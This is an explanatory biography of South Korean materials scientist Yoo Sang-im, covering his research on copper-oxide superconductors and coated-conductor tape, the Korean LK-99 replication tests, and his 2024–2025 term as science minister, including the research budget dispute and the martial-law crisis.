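# Yoo Sang-im: from superconductivity researcher to South Korea's science minister

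## Who is Yoo Sang-im, and what did he research?

Yoo Sang-im (유상임, also romanised Yu Sang-im, born 1959) is a South Korean materials scientist who was the country's Minister of Science and ICT from August 2024 to July 2025. Before that, he researched superconductors for more than three decades, first in the United States and Japan and then, from 1998, at Seoul National University.

Most of that work concerns how to make a single family of copper oxides carry large currents in strong magnetic fields while cooled only with liquid nitrogen.

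### Superconductors, and why the copper oxides mattered

A superconductor is a material that carries direct current with zero resistance and expels magnetic fields when cooled below its critical temperature, or Tc. Physicists call this expulsion the Meissner effect and treat it as a separate test, because zero resistance alone would not produce it. A material that was only a perfect conductor would keep whatever field ran through it when it cooled. The critical current density, Jc, is the largest current per unit of cross-sectional area that a superconductor can carry without resistance, usually given in amperes per square centimetre (A/cm²).

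The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury at 4.2 kelvin (K), the temperature of liquid helium. As Park (2021) recounts in *Phase stability of GdBa2Cu3O7-δ and fabrication of high performance GdBCO coated conductors*, a doctoral thesis that Yoo supervised, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found the first copper oxide superconductor in 1986. A year later another team reported yttrium barium copper oxide, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, which remains superconducting above 77 K, the boiling point of nitrogen. Liquid nitrogen is far cheaper and easier to handle than liquid helium. Most rare-earth elements can replace yttrium in the crystal, so the family is called REBCO, for rare-earth barium copper oxide.

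A superconductor needs more than a high Tc to be useful in cables or magnets. In a strong magnetic field, REBCO lets in some of the field as thin threads called flux lines, each with a core that doesn't superconduct. A current pushes these lines sideways, and if they move, they dissipate energy and resistance returns. Small defects in the crystal can hold the lines in place, an effect called flux pinning, so a sample's Jc depends as much on its defects as on its chemistry. Grain boundaries also limit the current, which runs along particular planes of the crystal and can hardly cross where two grains meet at an angle. A lump of randomly oriented REBCO grains therefore carries little current, however good each grain is.

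### Posts in Iowa, Tokyo and Seoul

Yoo earned a bachelor's degree in 1982 and a master's in 1984, in inorganic materials engineering at Seoul National University, and a doctorate in materials science and engineering at Iowa State University in 1992. These dates come from his laboratory's page at Seoul National University. He then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Profile] Yoo Sang-im, Nominee for Minister of Science and ICT* (2024).

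From 1993 to 1995 he was a visiting researcher at the Superconductivity Research Laboratory in Tokyo, and from 1995 to 1998 a senior researcher at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, which was developing magnetically levitated trains. He joined the Seoul faculty in 1998 as an assistant professor and rose to full professor. He was also a visiting scholar at Stanford University in 2005.

### Neodymium on barium's sites

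Yoo's dissertation, *Phase equilibria, superconductivity, and flux creep in Nd1+xBa2-xCu3O7+δ superconductors* (1992), written under R. W. McCallum, dealt with the neodymium member of the REBCO family. When heated, REBCO compounds break down into a different solid and a liquid, which have to recombine on cooling. This is called a peritectic reaction. The neodymium compound was attractive because it breaks down at a higher temperature than the yttrium one and solidifies from a wider range of melt compositions, which gives crystal growers more leeway.

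It also has a complication that the yttrium compound lacks. The neodymium ion is large enough to settle on sites in the crystal that belong to barium. In the formula Nd₁₊ₓBa₂₋ₓCu₃O₇, the number x measures how far this has gone, with x = 0 for the ideal crystal. Yoo mapped which compositions are stable and found single-phase material for x between 0.04 and 0.6. Along the way he identified a new compound, NdBa₆Cu₃Oy. (Its gadolinium counterpart turned up again in his group's work more than twenty years later.)

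The substitution lowers Tc because neodymium carries a charge of +3 and barium +2. The surplus charge draws extra oxygen into positions that are empty in the ideal crystal and reduces the number of mobile positive charges that carry the supercurrent. Yoo found that Tc stays constant, within experimental error, up to about x = 0.1, then drops significantly. The plot of Tc against x has two plateaus, much like the plot for the yttrium compound as it loses oxygen.

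He also tested whether the substituted sites could pin flux lines, which they might do if each one weakened superconductivity immediately around it. Jc, measured magnetically, rose only slightly, and the energy that holds the lines in place did not appear to change. Currents between grains also remained low.

### Growing the crystal in thin air

Melt processing remedies poor grain boundaries by partly melting the material and then cooling it slowly, so that large aligned crystals grow. This worked well with yttrium, but with neodymium in ordinary air it produced samples with a reduced Tc and a broad transition, because too much neodymium occupied barium sites.

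In Tokyo, Yoo joined Masato Murakami's group, which solved this by growing the crystals in less oxygen. *Melt processing for obtaining NdBa2Cu3Oy superconductors with high-Tc and large Jc* (Yoo and colleagues, 1994) describes growing them in flowing argon with 1% oxygen, compared with about 21% in air. The samples reached zero resistance at about 95 K, and the transition was only 1.5 K wide. At 77 K and in a field of 2 tesla, roughly that of a hospital MRI scanner, Jc was 20,000 A/cm². The team calculated Jc from the sample's magnetisation, a standard method for bulk pieces, rather than by passing a current of that size through it.

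*Flux Pinning in Melt Grown LRE123 Superconductors*, which Yoo wrote with Murakami, Sakai and colleagues, explains why less oxygen helps. Crystals with different amounts of substitution (x) melt at different temperatures, and the differences are large in low oxygen. As the melt cools, crystals with little substitution form first, at a temperature still too high for heavily substituted ones. In air, x ranges from 0 to 0.3 and resistance reaches zero only below 90 K, but in low oxygen x shifts towards zero and Tc recovers. The group cited a 1993 paper by Yoo and McCallum for the melting behaviour, so the Tokyo method drew directly on the diagram from Iowa.

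The group named its method oxygen-controlled melt growth. It follows the established process for yttrium, except that the oxygen pressure during growth is between a hundredth and a thousandth of an atmosphere. A separate anneal in oxygen at 300 °C follows, because the finished crystal still needs oxygen to superconduct well. The same method worked for samarium and europium.

Jc normally falls as the magnetic field rises, but in these crystals it fell, rose to a second peak, and then fell again. In the sample grown at the lowest oxygen level, Jc stayed above zero beyond 8 tesla at 77 K. Murakami and colleagues proposed that small regions with a little extra neodymium remain scattered through the crystal. In a weak field, these regions superconduct like the rest of the crystal and don't act as pinning sites. A stronger field, where pinning is needed, suppresses their superconductivity and turns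 them into pinning sites.

There is decent support for this. Electron microscopy and scanning tunnelling microscopy both showed neodymium-rich patches, which measured 10 to 30 nanometres across in the tunnelling images. Measurements between 82 and 90 K all fell on one curve, as expected if a single kind of defect is responsible. Adding more oxygen did not remove the peak, which counts against missing oxygen as the cause. But some crystals had another peak, at a field that did not change with temperature, and the neodymium patches could not explain it. The group suspected that some ordering of oxygen atoms caused this second peak, but left the question open.

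The Tokyo explanation returns to an idea from the dissertation, which had looked for pinning from substituted neodymium and found almost none. It attributes pinning to whole patches of altered composition, many atoms wide, that stop superconducting in strong magnetic fields.

Researchers at the railway institute then investigated whether such crystals could replace the magnets on a levitating train, which were coils of niobium-titanium wire in liquid helium at 4.2 K. In *Possibility of a superconducting bulk magnet for the Maglev train*, Fujimoto examined a design in which 32 REBCO discs, each 100 millimetres across and 20 millimetres thick, form one pole of a magnet cooled by liquid nitrogen. He thanked Yoo and other colleagues at the institute for experimental and analytical work. The comparison with yttrium was encouraging in strong fields: in an external field of 3 tesla, a samarium sample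 held about a third of the field it could trap with no external field, while an yttrium sample held almost nothing. But the design needed a current density of more than 100,000 A/cm², five times what Yoo's team had reported at 2 tesla in 1994. Fujimoto also noted that the crystals' mechanical strength limits the field they can trap.

### From crystals to tape

Cables, motors and most magnets need wire, but REBCO is a brittle ceramic, so manufacturers make coated conductor, a flexible metal tape with a very thin film of REBCO on it. *Field and temperature scaling of the critical current density in commercial REBCO* (2015), which compares tapes from six manufacturers, describes how they are built. Oxide layers on the metal serve as a template that lines up the REBCO crystals above, which avoids the grain-boundary problem. Silver protects the film from moisture, and copper stabilises the tape.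 In the sample from SuNAM, a company in Anseong, south of Seoul, the REBCO film was 1.4 micrometres thick, little more than 1% of the tape's total thickness of 110 micrometres.

Depositing that film was slow, which made the tape expensive. The process most closely linked with Yoo's name in Korea, reactive co-evaporation by deposition and reaction (RCE-DR), addresses this problem. *RCE-DR, a novel process for coated conductor fabrication with high throughput* (2014), by Lee, Lee and colleagues, including Yoo, describes it in detail.

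An electron beam sweeps over three metal sources, gadolinium, barium and copper, and evaporates them together onto the moving tape. Sensors track how fast each metal arrives, and a computer adjusts the beam to keep the mixture right. The resulting film is glassy, with no crystal order, and does not yet superconduct. The tape then runs through a furnace with two zones. The first has almost no oxygen. The second has more, but still only about 150 millitorr, or one five-thousandth of an atmosphere, and there the film turns into crystalline gadolinium barium copper oxide (GdBCO) in a single pass. According to Park, the whole heat treatment takes about two minutes. Older evaporation methods build up the superconductor in many thin layers, depositing and converting each one in turn.

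The film grows quickly because it forms from a liquid. In the first zone the glassy film becomes gadolinium oxide particles in a melt, and in the second the particles and melt recombine into GdBCO. Lee and colleagues compare this to the melt growth of bulk crystals, which Yoo had worked on in Japan, but here the film is about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Yoo's group estimates that it grows at more than 100 nanometres per second, compared with less than 10 for pulsed laser deposition and metal-organic chemical vapour deposition, two of the main rival methods, and less than 1 for a third, metal-organic deposition.

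The finished tape had a critical temperature of 94.5 K. At 77 K, with no external field, it carried an average of 794 amperes per centimetre of width, with a standard deviation of only about 2%. Lee and colleagues give two production speeds, 120 and 360 metres an hour. The second is for tape 4 millimetres wide, so the figures agree if the machine runs tape 12 millimetres wide.

### Who did what

The paper credits the process to SuNAM throughout. Its first two authors and its corresponding author, Seung-Hyun Moon, worked for the company, and *Recent progress on SuNAM's Coated Conductor Development*, by Moon, Lee and Lee, calls the process "proprietary". But Yoo's group has described it as joint work. The published research suggests that SuNAM built and ran the production line, while the university worked out what happens inside the film and how to improve it. Yoo's students did some of the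 university's work, including Jung-Woo Lee, a co-author of the 2014 paper, who completed his doctorate under Yoo in 2013 with a thesis on the stability and processing of these films.

The clearest example of the university's share is a map of the conditions under which GdBCO can exist. For *Stability phase diagram of GdBa2Cu3O7-δ in low oxygen pressures* (2014), Lee, Choi and colleagues deposited glassy films, heated them at a series of temperatures and low oxygen pressures, cooled them abruptly to freeze the result, and checked which compounds had formed. Between 20 and 100 millitorr, the boundary follows the equation

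log₁₀ P = 10.85 − 13,880 / T

where P is the oxygen pressure in torr and T the temperature in kelvin. At 100 millitorr this puts the limit near 898 °C. Above it GdBCO decomposes into gadolinium oxide and liquid, and below it the compound is stable. In ordinary air the decomposition yields a different solid, so the diagrams already available for air could not guide the process. The map also makes sense of the two-zone furnace: at a fixed temperature, raising the oxygen pressure carries the film across the boundary, from melt to superconductor.

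The equation holds for gadolinium, barium and copper in the finished crystal's ratio of 1:2:3, but the production line uses a ratio of 1:1:2.5 because the extra gadolinium helps the film grow. Park redrew the map for the production mixture and found the boundary at much lower temperatures, about 45 degrees lower at 100 millitorr. He also found that well-aligned crystals grow only within about 20 degrees below the boundary, a narrow range to maintain on a moving tape.

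### The weakness in magnetic fields

According to Park, RCE-DR tape has the highest Jc at 77 K without a magnetic field, but in a field its Jc is lower than that of tapes from competing processes. This is a drawback because most of the machines that might use the tape have strong magnetic fields. Park traced the lower in-field Jc to leftover gadolinium oxide particles, which average about 120 nanometres and are too coarse to work well as pinning sites.

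Yoo's group tried several remedies. In *Enhanced Pinning Properties of GdBa2Cu3O7-δ Coated Conductors via a Post-Annealing Process*, Lee, Choi and colleagues reheated finished SuNAM tape at 800 °C in low oxygen, which improved the pinning and raised the zero-resistance temperature from 89.9 to 93.7 K. Park, Oh and colleagues tried to make the particles smaller before the superconductor formed, but got no improvement because air had contaminated the glassy film between the two steps. In a later thesis, Park reduced the average size of the oxide particles from 137 to 73 nanometres by growing them at lower temperatures.

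The smallest particles did not give the best tape, however, because refining them also somewhat reduced the current in zero field. Park's best results were 4.82 million A/cm² at 77 K without a field and 0.22 million in a field of 1 tesla perpendicular to the tape, so even the improved material lost about 95% of its capacity at 1 tesla. Cooling well below 77 K raises the current again but rules out simple liquid-nitrogen cooling.

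Laboratories abroad have nonetheless studied SuNAM's tape, and not only to test its current. *Electron Beam Characterization of REBCO-Coated Conductors at Cryogenic Conditions* (2023) examines two materials, one of which is a SuNAM tape with a 1,600-nanometre RCE-DR film.

### Magnetic materials, other work and awards

Yoo also studied materials other than superconductors. His department's page at Seoul National University lists magnetic materials among his interests, including manganites and the ferrites used in permanent magnets. Manganites are oxides whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, so they can act as sensors. One of his 2012 papers describes a way to strengthen this response in weak fields by mixing a manganite with lanthanum oxide. He also worked on thin-film solar cells and on insulating materials for capacitors. The page, which seems to date from about 2012,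 credits him with 150 journal papers and 22 patents, including US patents on the chemical solutions used to make superconducting films by metal-organic deposition.

His early awards were for his work in Japan. The Superconductivity Research Laboratory gave him its Director's Award in 1994, and in 2000 he received a Japanese award of merit for research on high-temperature superconductors. His laboratory's page and The Asia Business Daily give different names for the body that gave the 2000 award, possibly because of translation. He became a fellow of Britain's Institute of Physics in 2004 and won the SeAH academic award of the Korean Institute of Metals and Materials in 2016. The National Academy of Engineering of Korea admitted him in 2020. He also served as president of the Korean Ceramic Society and of the Korean Society of Superconductivity and Cryogenics, which later organised Korea's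 tests of LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor.

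## What part did he play in Korean superconductivity and the LK-99 tests?

Yoo was a senior figure in Korean superconductivity when the LK-99 claim appeared in 2023, but he has no documented role in testing it. The superconductivity society ran the tests under another president, and laboratories other than his made the samples, including one at his own university.

### Offices and editorships

Yoo became president of two learned societies, according to his laboratory's page at Seoul National University. He served the Korea Institute of Applied Superconductivity and Cryogenics from 2001 as academic director, editorial director, vice-president and then president. He held two directorships in the Korean Ceramic Society, from 2000, before becoming its vice-president and president. The ceramic society was founded in 1957 and has members from mechanical, electronic and chemical engineering, according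 to Kookmin University's *Professor Lee Kee Sung (School of Mechanical Engineering) Assumes Office* (2026).

Neither the page nor The Asia Business Daily's 2024 profile of him gives dates for the two presidencies. He probably became president of both bodies after about 2012, because his department's older page at Seoul National University lists no post higher than vice-president in the superconductivity body and business director in the ceramic one.

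Press profiles say Yoo led the Korean Society of Superconductivity and Cryogenics, the society that tested LK-99, but Yoo's page names an institute instead. KISAC (2020), the abstract book of a conference held that August, lists that institute and a separate Korean Superconductivity Society as the organisers. The present society's quarterly, *Progress in Superconductivity and Cryogenics*, launched in 1999, is the official journal of both. That society looks like a merger of the two, in which case Yoo probably led the institute before they joined. In August 2023 the present society's president was Choi Kyung-dal.

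Yoo also sat on the editorial board of the international journal *Superconductor Science and Technology* from 2003 to 2008, and joined the board of *Electronic Materials Letters* in 2011. At the university, he directed the Research Institute of Advanced Materials, according to Daum News' *SNU professor Yoo Sang-im named new minister of science and ICT*.

### The claim

On 22 July 2023 a Korean team posted two preprints, not yet peer-reviewed, about a material it called LK-99. The team's leaders were Lee Suk-bae, chief executive of the Quantum Energy Research Centre, a small Seoul company, and Kim Hyun-tak, a research professor at William & Mary in Virginia (Kim, 2023, *Academics say no scientific proof for LK-99 as superconductor*). They claimed that LK-99 superconducts at ordinary pressure up to about 400 K (127 °C). Lanthanum hydride superconducts at 260 K, but only under 190 gigapascals,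 nearly two million times atmospheric pressure.

LK-99 is a lead phosphate with the crystal structure of the mineral apatite, in which copper replaces roughly one lead atom in ten. The recipe was to heat lanarkite, a compound of lead, sulphur and oxygen, with copper phosphide at 925 °C in a sealed quartz tube. The method needed no high-pressure equipment, so laboratories around the world tried to make LK-99 within days.

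Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023), in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, set out the five main pieces of evidence in the preprints:

- a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet at room temperature
- strong diamagnetism, meaning that the material repelled magnetic fields, at temperatures up to 350 K
- a shift towards diamagnetism near 400 K
- a sharp drop in resistance near 400 K
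- sudden jumps in voltage as the current increased, which a superconductor shows when the current passes its critical value

### The society's committee

The superconductivity society had meant to wait for other laboratories' results. It changed its mind as the controversy grew and other researchers made unverified claims of their own, and it announced a verification committee on 2 August (KED Global, *S.Korean academics to verify truth of room-temperature superconductor*, 2023). The chairman was Kim Chang-young, a physicist at Seoul National University and deputy head of a research centre on strongly correlated electrons. His entry at KAST, the Korean academy of science and technology, lists his fields as correlated materials, topological materials and unconventional superconductors.

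The committee initially judged, before any Korean replication, that the data in the two preprints and the public videos did not support the claim. It also argued that non-superconducting materials could produce the movement in the video, according to Daum News' *Academic body invalidates superconductor research results*.

The society had emailed the company at the end of July to ask for original samples to measure. Choi told The Asia Business Daily's *[Reading Science] "LK-99 Domestic Verification Stalled Due to Material Shortage"* that the company offered to send them two to four weeks after an overseas journal finished peer review. He asked it to hurry but got no reply. The committee therefore had to make LK-99 itself, which was also slow because no Korean supplier had the lead sulphate and it had to come from China.

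Meanwhile, a social media post from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on 31 July sent "theme stocks" up, and one from the University of Maryland on 9 August sent them down. Choi called both posts premature.

The company had still not supplied a sample when the committee finished in December, so the Korean tests examined the published recipe rather than the material used in the original measurements.

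### What the laboratories made and measured

On 31 August, the society published its first replication results, from Hanyang, Seoul National and Pusan universities and Pohang University of Science and Technology (POSTECH) (The Asia Business Daily, *Four Domestic Research Labs Say "LK-99 Is Not a Superconductor"*). Further results followed on 14 September from Kyung Hee University, Pusan and the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science (KRISS) (The Asia Business Daily, *Was the "Dream Material" Room-Temperature Superconductor LK-99 Ultimately an Illusion?*).

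| Laboratory | What it made | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hanyang (high-pressure physics) | Samples close to LK-99 in composition and character | A sudden change in resistance, but resistivity of about 1,000 ohm-centimetres, closer to an insulator than a conductor; magnetic behaviour unlike a superconductor's |
| Seoul National (complex materials) | Samples by the published method, with a somewhat different crystal structure | Resistivity five to ten times higher on cooling; mostly weak diamagnetism |
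| POSTECH (physics) | Single crystals, by a different process | Insulating |
| Pusan (quantum materials) | Two types of sample, with slightly different proportions of starting materials | Resistance higher at low temperature, as in a semiconductor, with changes between 150 and 180 K |
| Kyung Hee (energy materials) | One type by the published method, with much copper sulphide; another by a method that avoided it | Both insulating at room temperature; weakly paramagnetic with the sulphide, weakly diamagnetic without it |
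| KRISS | Material sintered at 730–900 °C for ten hours, in tests of how to make LK-99's lead phosphate | Ferromagnetic, but insulating |

Weak diamagnetism is weak evidence of superconductivity because many ordinary materials, such as graphite, have it. The differences between the samples are more informative. One was attracted to a magnet like iron, others were faintly repelled or faintly attracted, and resistivity also varied. This suggests that the recipe does not reliably produce the same material.

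The Pusan group's paper, *Synthesis and characterization of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O polycrystalline samples* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2023), explains why. The group followed the recipe, cut the finished pellet in two and examined both pieces. Both contained the intended apatite, copper sulphide and several leftover lead compounds, but in different proportions.

The chemistry makes this almost unavoidable. At the ratio the group used, five units of lanarkite to six of copper phosphide, the mixture contains 18 copper atoms for each unit of LK-99, which has room for only one. The other 17 are left over, along with five sulphur atoms that have no place in the crystal. Copper and sulphur combine readily, and changing the ratio does not solve the problem.

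Kim and colleagues then tried ingredients without sulphur, lead phosphate and copper oxide, in exactly the right proportions. The lead phosphate was too stable to react and the copper oxide tended to evaporate, so no LK-99 formed. (The committee had mentioned a nearly pure Pusan sample in September, but the paper does not describe one.)

The committee published its white paper on 13 December. The Asia Business Daily's *Superconductivity Society Verification Committee* lists the eight laboratories that took part: the six in the table and two at Sungkyunkwan University. None found superconductivity at room temperature or low temperature. The committee concluded that there was "no evidence at all" that LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor, and that most results pointed to an insulator with very high resistivity.

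It also stated that no replication in Korea or abroad had shown zero resistance and the Meissner effect. The safest reading is that none had shown both together, since Kim and colleagues cite one preprint that reported zero resistance above 100 K.

### How copper sulphide imitates a superconductor

Failed replications alone could not settle whether LK-99 was a superconductor, because the company could always answer that its own samples were better. An explanation of the original measurements made the case against it much stronger. Some of the Korean samples had behaved a little like superconductors near 100 °C, and the committee attributed this to impurities.

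The main suspected cause of the resistance drop is copper(I) sulphide, Cu₂S, which changes its crystal structure at about 380 K and has lower resistance below that temperature. When a sample containing enough of it cools through 380 K, the resistance drops suddenly, as a superconductor's does at its critical temperature, but not to zero. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, pointed out that the structural change, at 108.4 °C, matches the drop reported in the preprints. The preprints' X-ray data also show copper sulphide in the original material.

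At the University of Houston, Habamahoro and colleagues tested the idea directly. They made two samples by the published route, both of which contained copper sulphide. They also made a third without it, and a pellet of pure copper sulphide.

One of the samples made by the published route reproduced the resistance drop (though not to zero), the magnetic shift and the voltage jumps. Pure copper sulphide also showed these effects, but the sample without the sulphide showed none of them and had a resistivity above 100 billion ohm-centimetres. Together, these results are good evidence that the sulphide impurity caused the effects.

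The voltage jumps came from heating. The team attached a thermometer to the sample and found that a larger current warmed it until the copper sulphide changed structure and its resistance rose sharply. On a graph of voltage against current, this looks like a superconductor pushed past its critical current.

In the other sample made by the published route, the resistance changed in the same temperature range but rose instead of falling as the sample cooled. The Houston team suggested that differences in preparation might be the reason but did not investigate further.

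The preprints reported diamagnetism stronger than that of a perfect superconductor, which is physically impossible, so there was probably an error in the measurement or the calculation. The Houston team did not reproduce the floating sample shown in the video, but noted that its heavy end never left the magnet, whereas a REBCO crystal can hover freely because of flux pinning. The sample in the video may instead have been ferromagnetic, like the material at KRISS, since a magnet can tilt a ferromagnetic flake upwards while one edge stays down.

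The explanation has held up. In *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026), Teknowijoyo, Napoletani and colleagues accepted that copper sulphide accounts for the 2023 measurements and looked for superconductivity at lower temperatures. They found magnetic anomalies that resembled it, but traced them to another copper sulphide, CuS, whose magnetic clusters freeze into a disordered state. A stronger magnetic field raised the freezing temperature, whereas it would have suppressed superconductivity.

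### Yoo and the tests

Much of the LK-99 dispute depended on which compounds form when a mixture is heated, a question Yoo had worked on since his doctorate. However, the reports on the tests do not mention him as a committee member, tester or commentator, though they name Kim Chang-young as chairman and quote Choi as president.

Yoo's post at Seoul National University does not connect him to the tests either. The university's samples came from its complex-materials group, and Yoo's laboratory, in the materials science department, is not among the eight laboratories in the white paper. The Asia Business Daily's 2024 profile and KoreaWho's *Minister of Science and ICT Yoo Sang-im* (2024) both mention his presidency of the superconductivity society but not LK-99, although a part in the country's best-known superconductivity dispute would have been obvious to mention.

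He could still have been involved. The press reports do not list the committee's other members, and a former president might well have given advice in private, but there is no evidence that he did.

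## How did he become minister, and why did he leave?

President Yoon Suk-yeol made Yoo science minister in August 2024, when a large cut in research spending had turned many scientists against the government. Yoo left eleven months later because the next president, Lee Jae-myung, picked his own science minister. The Constitutional Court had removed Yoon from office over his declaration of martial law.

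### Nomination and hearing

The science ministry handles research funding, telecommunications and AI policy. One of its offices oversees budgeting for all national research projects, reviews proposed investments and evaluates results, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Ministry of Science vows to increase R&D budget in 2025* (2024). But the ministry cannot set research spending alone, because the finance ministry has a large say and the National Assembly votes on the final budget.

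When a South Korean president nominates a minister, an Assembly committee questions the nominee at a hearing. The president can then make the appointment even if the Assembly objects.

Yoon nominated Yoo on 18 July 2024 to succeed Lee Jong-ho, another former Seoul National University professor, who had held the post since Yoon took office in May 2022. The president's chief of staff, Chung Jin-suk, cited Yoo's research background and his "ample experience in communicating with the government, industry representatives and researchers", as Son reported in *Yoon names SNU prof. as new science minister* (2024). That experience probably mattered more than usual, since the new minister's first job was to calm the row over the budget.

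The next day Yoo told reporters that "we need to focus on restoring and securing technological sovereignty" because the great powers were competing for technological dominance, according to DT Next's *South Korean Science Minister nominee vows to renovate R&D system*. Technological sovereignty usually means being able to develop important technologies without depending on other countries. Yoo applied the term to AI, quantum technology and advanced biotechnology, and promised to reform the research system so that Korea could lead in them.

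Critics doubted that a materials scientist knew enough about information and communications technology, which makes up half of the ministry's remit. Yoo replied that he had worked on materials and components the field needs, such as those for AI chips. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Candidate Yusangim*, he also argued that a recognised expert in any field can understand and judge matters in another. His answer was fair for hardware, but it hardly addressed the regulation of telephone companies, which took up much of his last three months in office.

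At the hearing on 8 August, Yoo criticised the preliminary feasibility study, a review that large government projects must pass to receive funding. He said AI and advanced biotechnology were too urgent for the existing format, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Urgency of AI and Advanced Bio"*. He wanted more joint research with countries at Korea's level or above. He reasoned that Korea now competes with the United States, Europe, Japan and China, and can only raise its own level by working with the strongest.

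He was less well prepared on AI law. When Jo In-cheol of the opposition Democratic Party asked whether he knew that a committee had already passed an AI Basic Act, Yoo said he did not.

Yoo took office on 16 August. His inaugural speech set out four aims: a lead in strategic technologies, a better research system, more scientists and engineers, and policies to help with everyday costs, such as more competition between telephone companies. He also promised to end feasibility studies for research projects and improve the system for evaluating research, both of which his predecessor, Lee Jong-ho, had announced but not completed. He called on the government-funded research institutes to reform. "Our competitiveness comes from speed," Yoo told his staff, according to The Asia Business Daily's *New Minister of Science and ICT Emphasizes AI*.

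### The research cut he inherited

The dispute began on 28 June 2023, when Yoon unexpectedly ordered Lee Jong-ho to reconsider state research programmes from scratch. The president spoke of an "R&D cartel", meaning groups protecting their own interests in research funding. The Korea Times (2023) reported that the ministry then withdrew the 2024 research budget it had already drawn up. Officials warned the Korean Federation of Science and Technology Societies and other scientific associations that their government support might fall by up to 70%.

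The Assembly passed the reduced budget of 26.5 trillion won (about $20 billion) that December, 4.6 trillion won (15%) less than in 2023, according to *National Assembly approves historic 15% cut to R&D budget* (2023). This was the first cut to research spending in 33 years.

Scientists objected to the way the government made the cut as well as to its size. At an Assembly hearing on the 2024 budget, a speaker from science and engineering, the first in about 11 years, criticised the reductions. The Asia Business Daily's *First Science and Engineering Appointment in 11 Years* quotes a warning that last-minute revisions might make spending less efficient, the opposite of what Yoon said he wanted. In *New science minister faces urgent tasks in AI, research and talent retention* (2025), the physicist Oh Se-jung, a former president of Seoul National University, says some graduate students gave up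 on research careers.

Yoo sympathised with researchers but did not say that the cut was a mistake. On the day of his nomination he recalled that budget constraints had once disrupted a big project of his own, Daum News reported. He said that a limited budget made hard choices inevitable and that many scientists saw the lack of communication as the problem. He promised to consult them about which research needed money. The next day he admitted "regrettable shortcomings" in how the government had dealt with scientists over the budget.

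A week later Yoo criticized phrases such as "dividing up the pie", which accused researchers of sharing out public money among themselves, as Yoon's talk of a cartel had. He said such phrases hurt scientists' pride and kept young people out of the profession, The Asia Business Daily's *Candidate Yusangim* reported on 26 July. He acknowledged that abuses might exist and promised to monitor research money closely, but objected to condemning everyone for the faults of some.

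Spending rose again while he was minister. The government proposed 29.7 trillion won for 2025, an increase of 11.8%, and the Assembly approved about 29.6 trillion. Whether this fully reversed the cut depends on the figure for 2023. The December 2023 report implies 31.1 trillion won, which would leave the 2025 budget about 5% short. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Regret over Budget Cut for Next-Generation Small Modular Reactors"* (2024) calls the proposal a record and gives 29.3 trillion for 2023, which would put 2025 about 1% ahead. The two figures probably differ because the government later stopped counting some spending as research.

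Yoo can take only part of the credit, because the head of the ministry's budgeting office had promised to address scientists' concerns in the 2025 budget before Yoo arrived. The recovery was also uneven. Oh wrote in July 2025 that the government still had not resolved the cuts to small basic research grants, which support individual scientists through their careers, leaving that problem to Yoo's successor.

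The Asia Business Daily reported that in October 2025 Yoo's successor acknowledged to an Assembly committee that Choi Sang-mok, then the president's senior secretary for economic affairs, had ordered the main part of the research budget cut to 10 trillion won. The pressure for the original cut therefore came from the presidential office, and a science minister, whether Lee Jong-ho or Yoo, had limited room to resist it.

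The research budget became a political weapon again while Yoo was in office. On 12 December 2024, nine days after declaring martial law, Yoon accused the opposition in a national address of stifling growth by cutting research. The Assembly had cut the government's proposal by 81.5 billion won, or 0.3%. Yoo's complaint was much narrower than the president's. He told reporters that he regretted the reduction because scientists considered even the full 29.7 trillion won too little, but he singled out only one project, a sodium-cooled nuclear reactor whose funding had dropped from 7 billion won to 700 million. He said he would try to get more money from the Assembly.

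### Martial law

Yoon announced martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, the first such declaration since 1980. He lifted it at about 4:30 the next morning, after the Assembly voted against it, as the Washington think tank CSIS reported in *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* (2024).

Yoo was not at the Cabinet meeting that preceded the declaration of martial law. It ran from 10:17 to 10:22 p.m., and the official list of the 11 people present does not include him. He is on the list for the meeting that ended martial law, which ran from 4:27 to 4:29 a.m. The Asia Business Daily's *MoIS* (2024) gives both lists, which the presidential office had supplied to the interior ministry.

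At first, Yoo did not say which meetings he had attended. When reporters asked him on the morning of 5 December, he answered, "Isn't it all known?" and then, "Let's leave it at that." Later that day he sent the ministry's press corps a statement, which The Asia Business Daily reported in *Yusangim Gwagi "Did Not Attend Martial Law State Council Meeting"*. He wrote that he had been unable to attend the first meeting, but that after someone contacted him at around 2:30 a.m., he went to the presidential office and "actively" argued there for lifting martial law.

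The attendance lists support his account of where he was. His claim to have argued for lifting martial law is harder to assess, because the minutes of the second meeting mention no remarks except those of the defence minister, who presented the proposal. Yoo may have spoken in the two hours between the call and the start of the meeting. The Assembly had already voted by then, so arguing to end martial law was far less risky than opposing it to Yoon's face at 10:17 p.m. would have been. Only two ministers openly did that, according to The Korea Times' *Cabinet members felt frozen with fear* (2025).

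When asked whether the whole Cabinet should resign, Yoo said he had to act responsibly and would carry on with his duties. On 16 December, he told senior staff that he felt a "heavy responsibility" as a Cabinet member and that the ministry's main work must continue, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im, Ministry of Science and ICT*.

By then the Assembly had impeached Yoon and sent the case to the Constitutional Court. Three of the court's nine seats were empty, and removing a president takes at least six votes, so a single dissenting judge could have saved him. On 31 December Choi Sang-mok, the acting president, told the Cabinet he was appointing new justices. Yoo was one of three members who strongly opposed the decision, along with the labour minister, Kim Moon-soo, and the minister of government legislation, Lee Wan-kyu. The Korea Times did not report Yoo's reasons. His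 objection could have been constitutional, since Yoon's party argued that an acting president had no power to make such appointments, but adding judges also made Yoon's removal more likely.

The court removed Yoon on 4 April 2025, so Yoo spent much of his term in a caretaker government. The two big problems his ministry faced outside AI both came in those months.

### America's "sensitive country" list

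In January 2025 the US Department of Energy added South Korea to its list of "sensitive" countries, whose nationals need extra checks before they work with the department's laboratories. The list already included China, Russia and Iran. The department put South Korea in the lowest tier, but it was the only country on the list with a mutual defence treaty with the United States. The South Korean government learned of the decision only in March, through what Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul called "unofficial channels".

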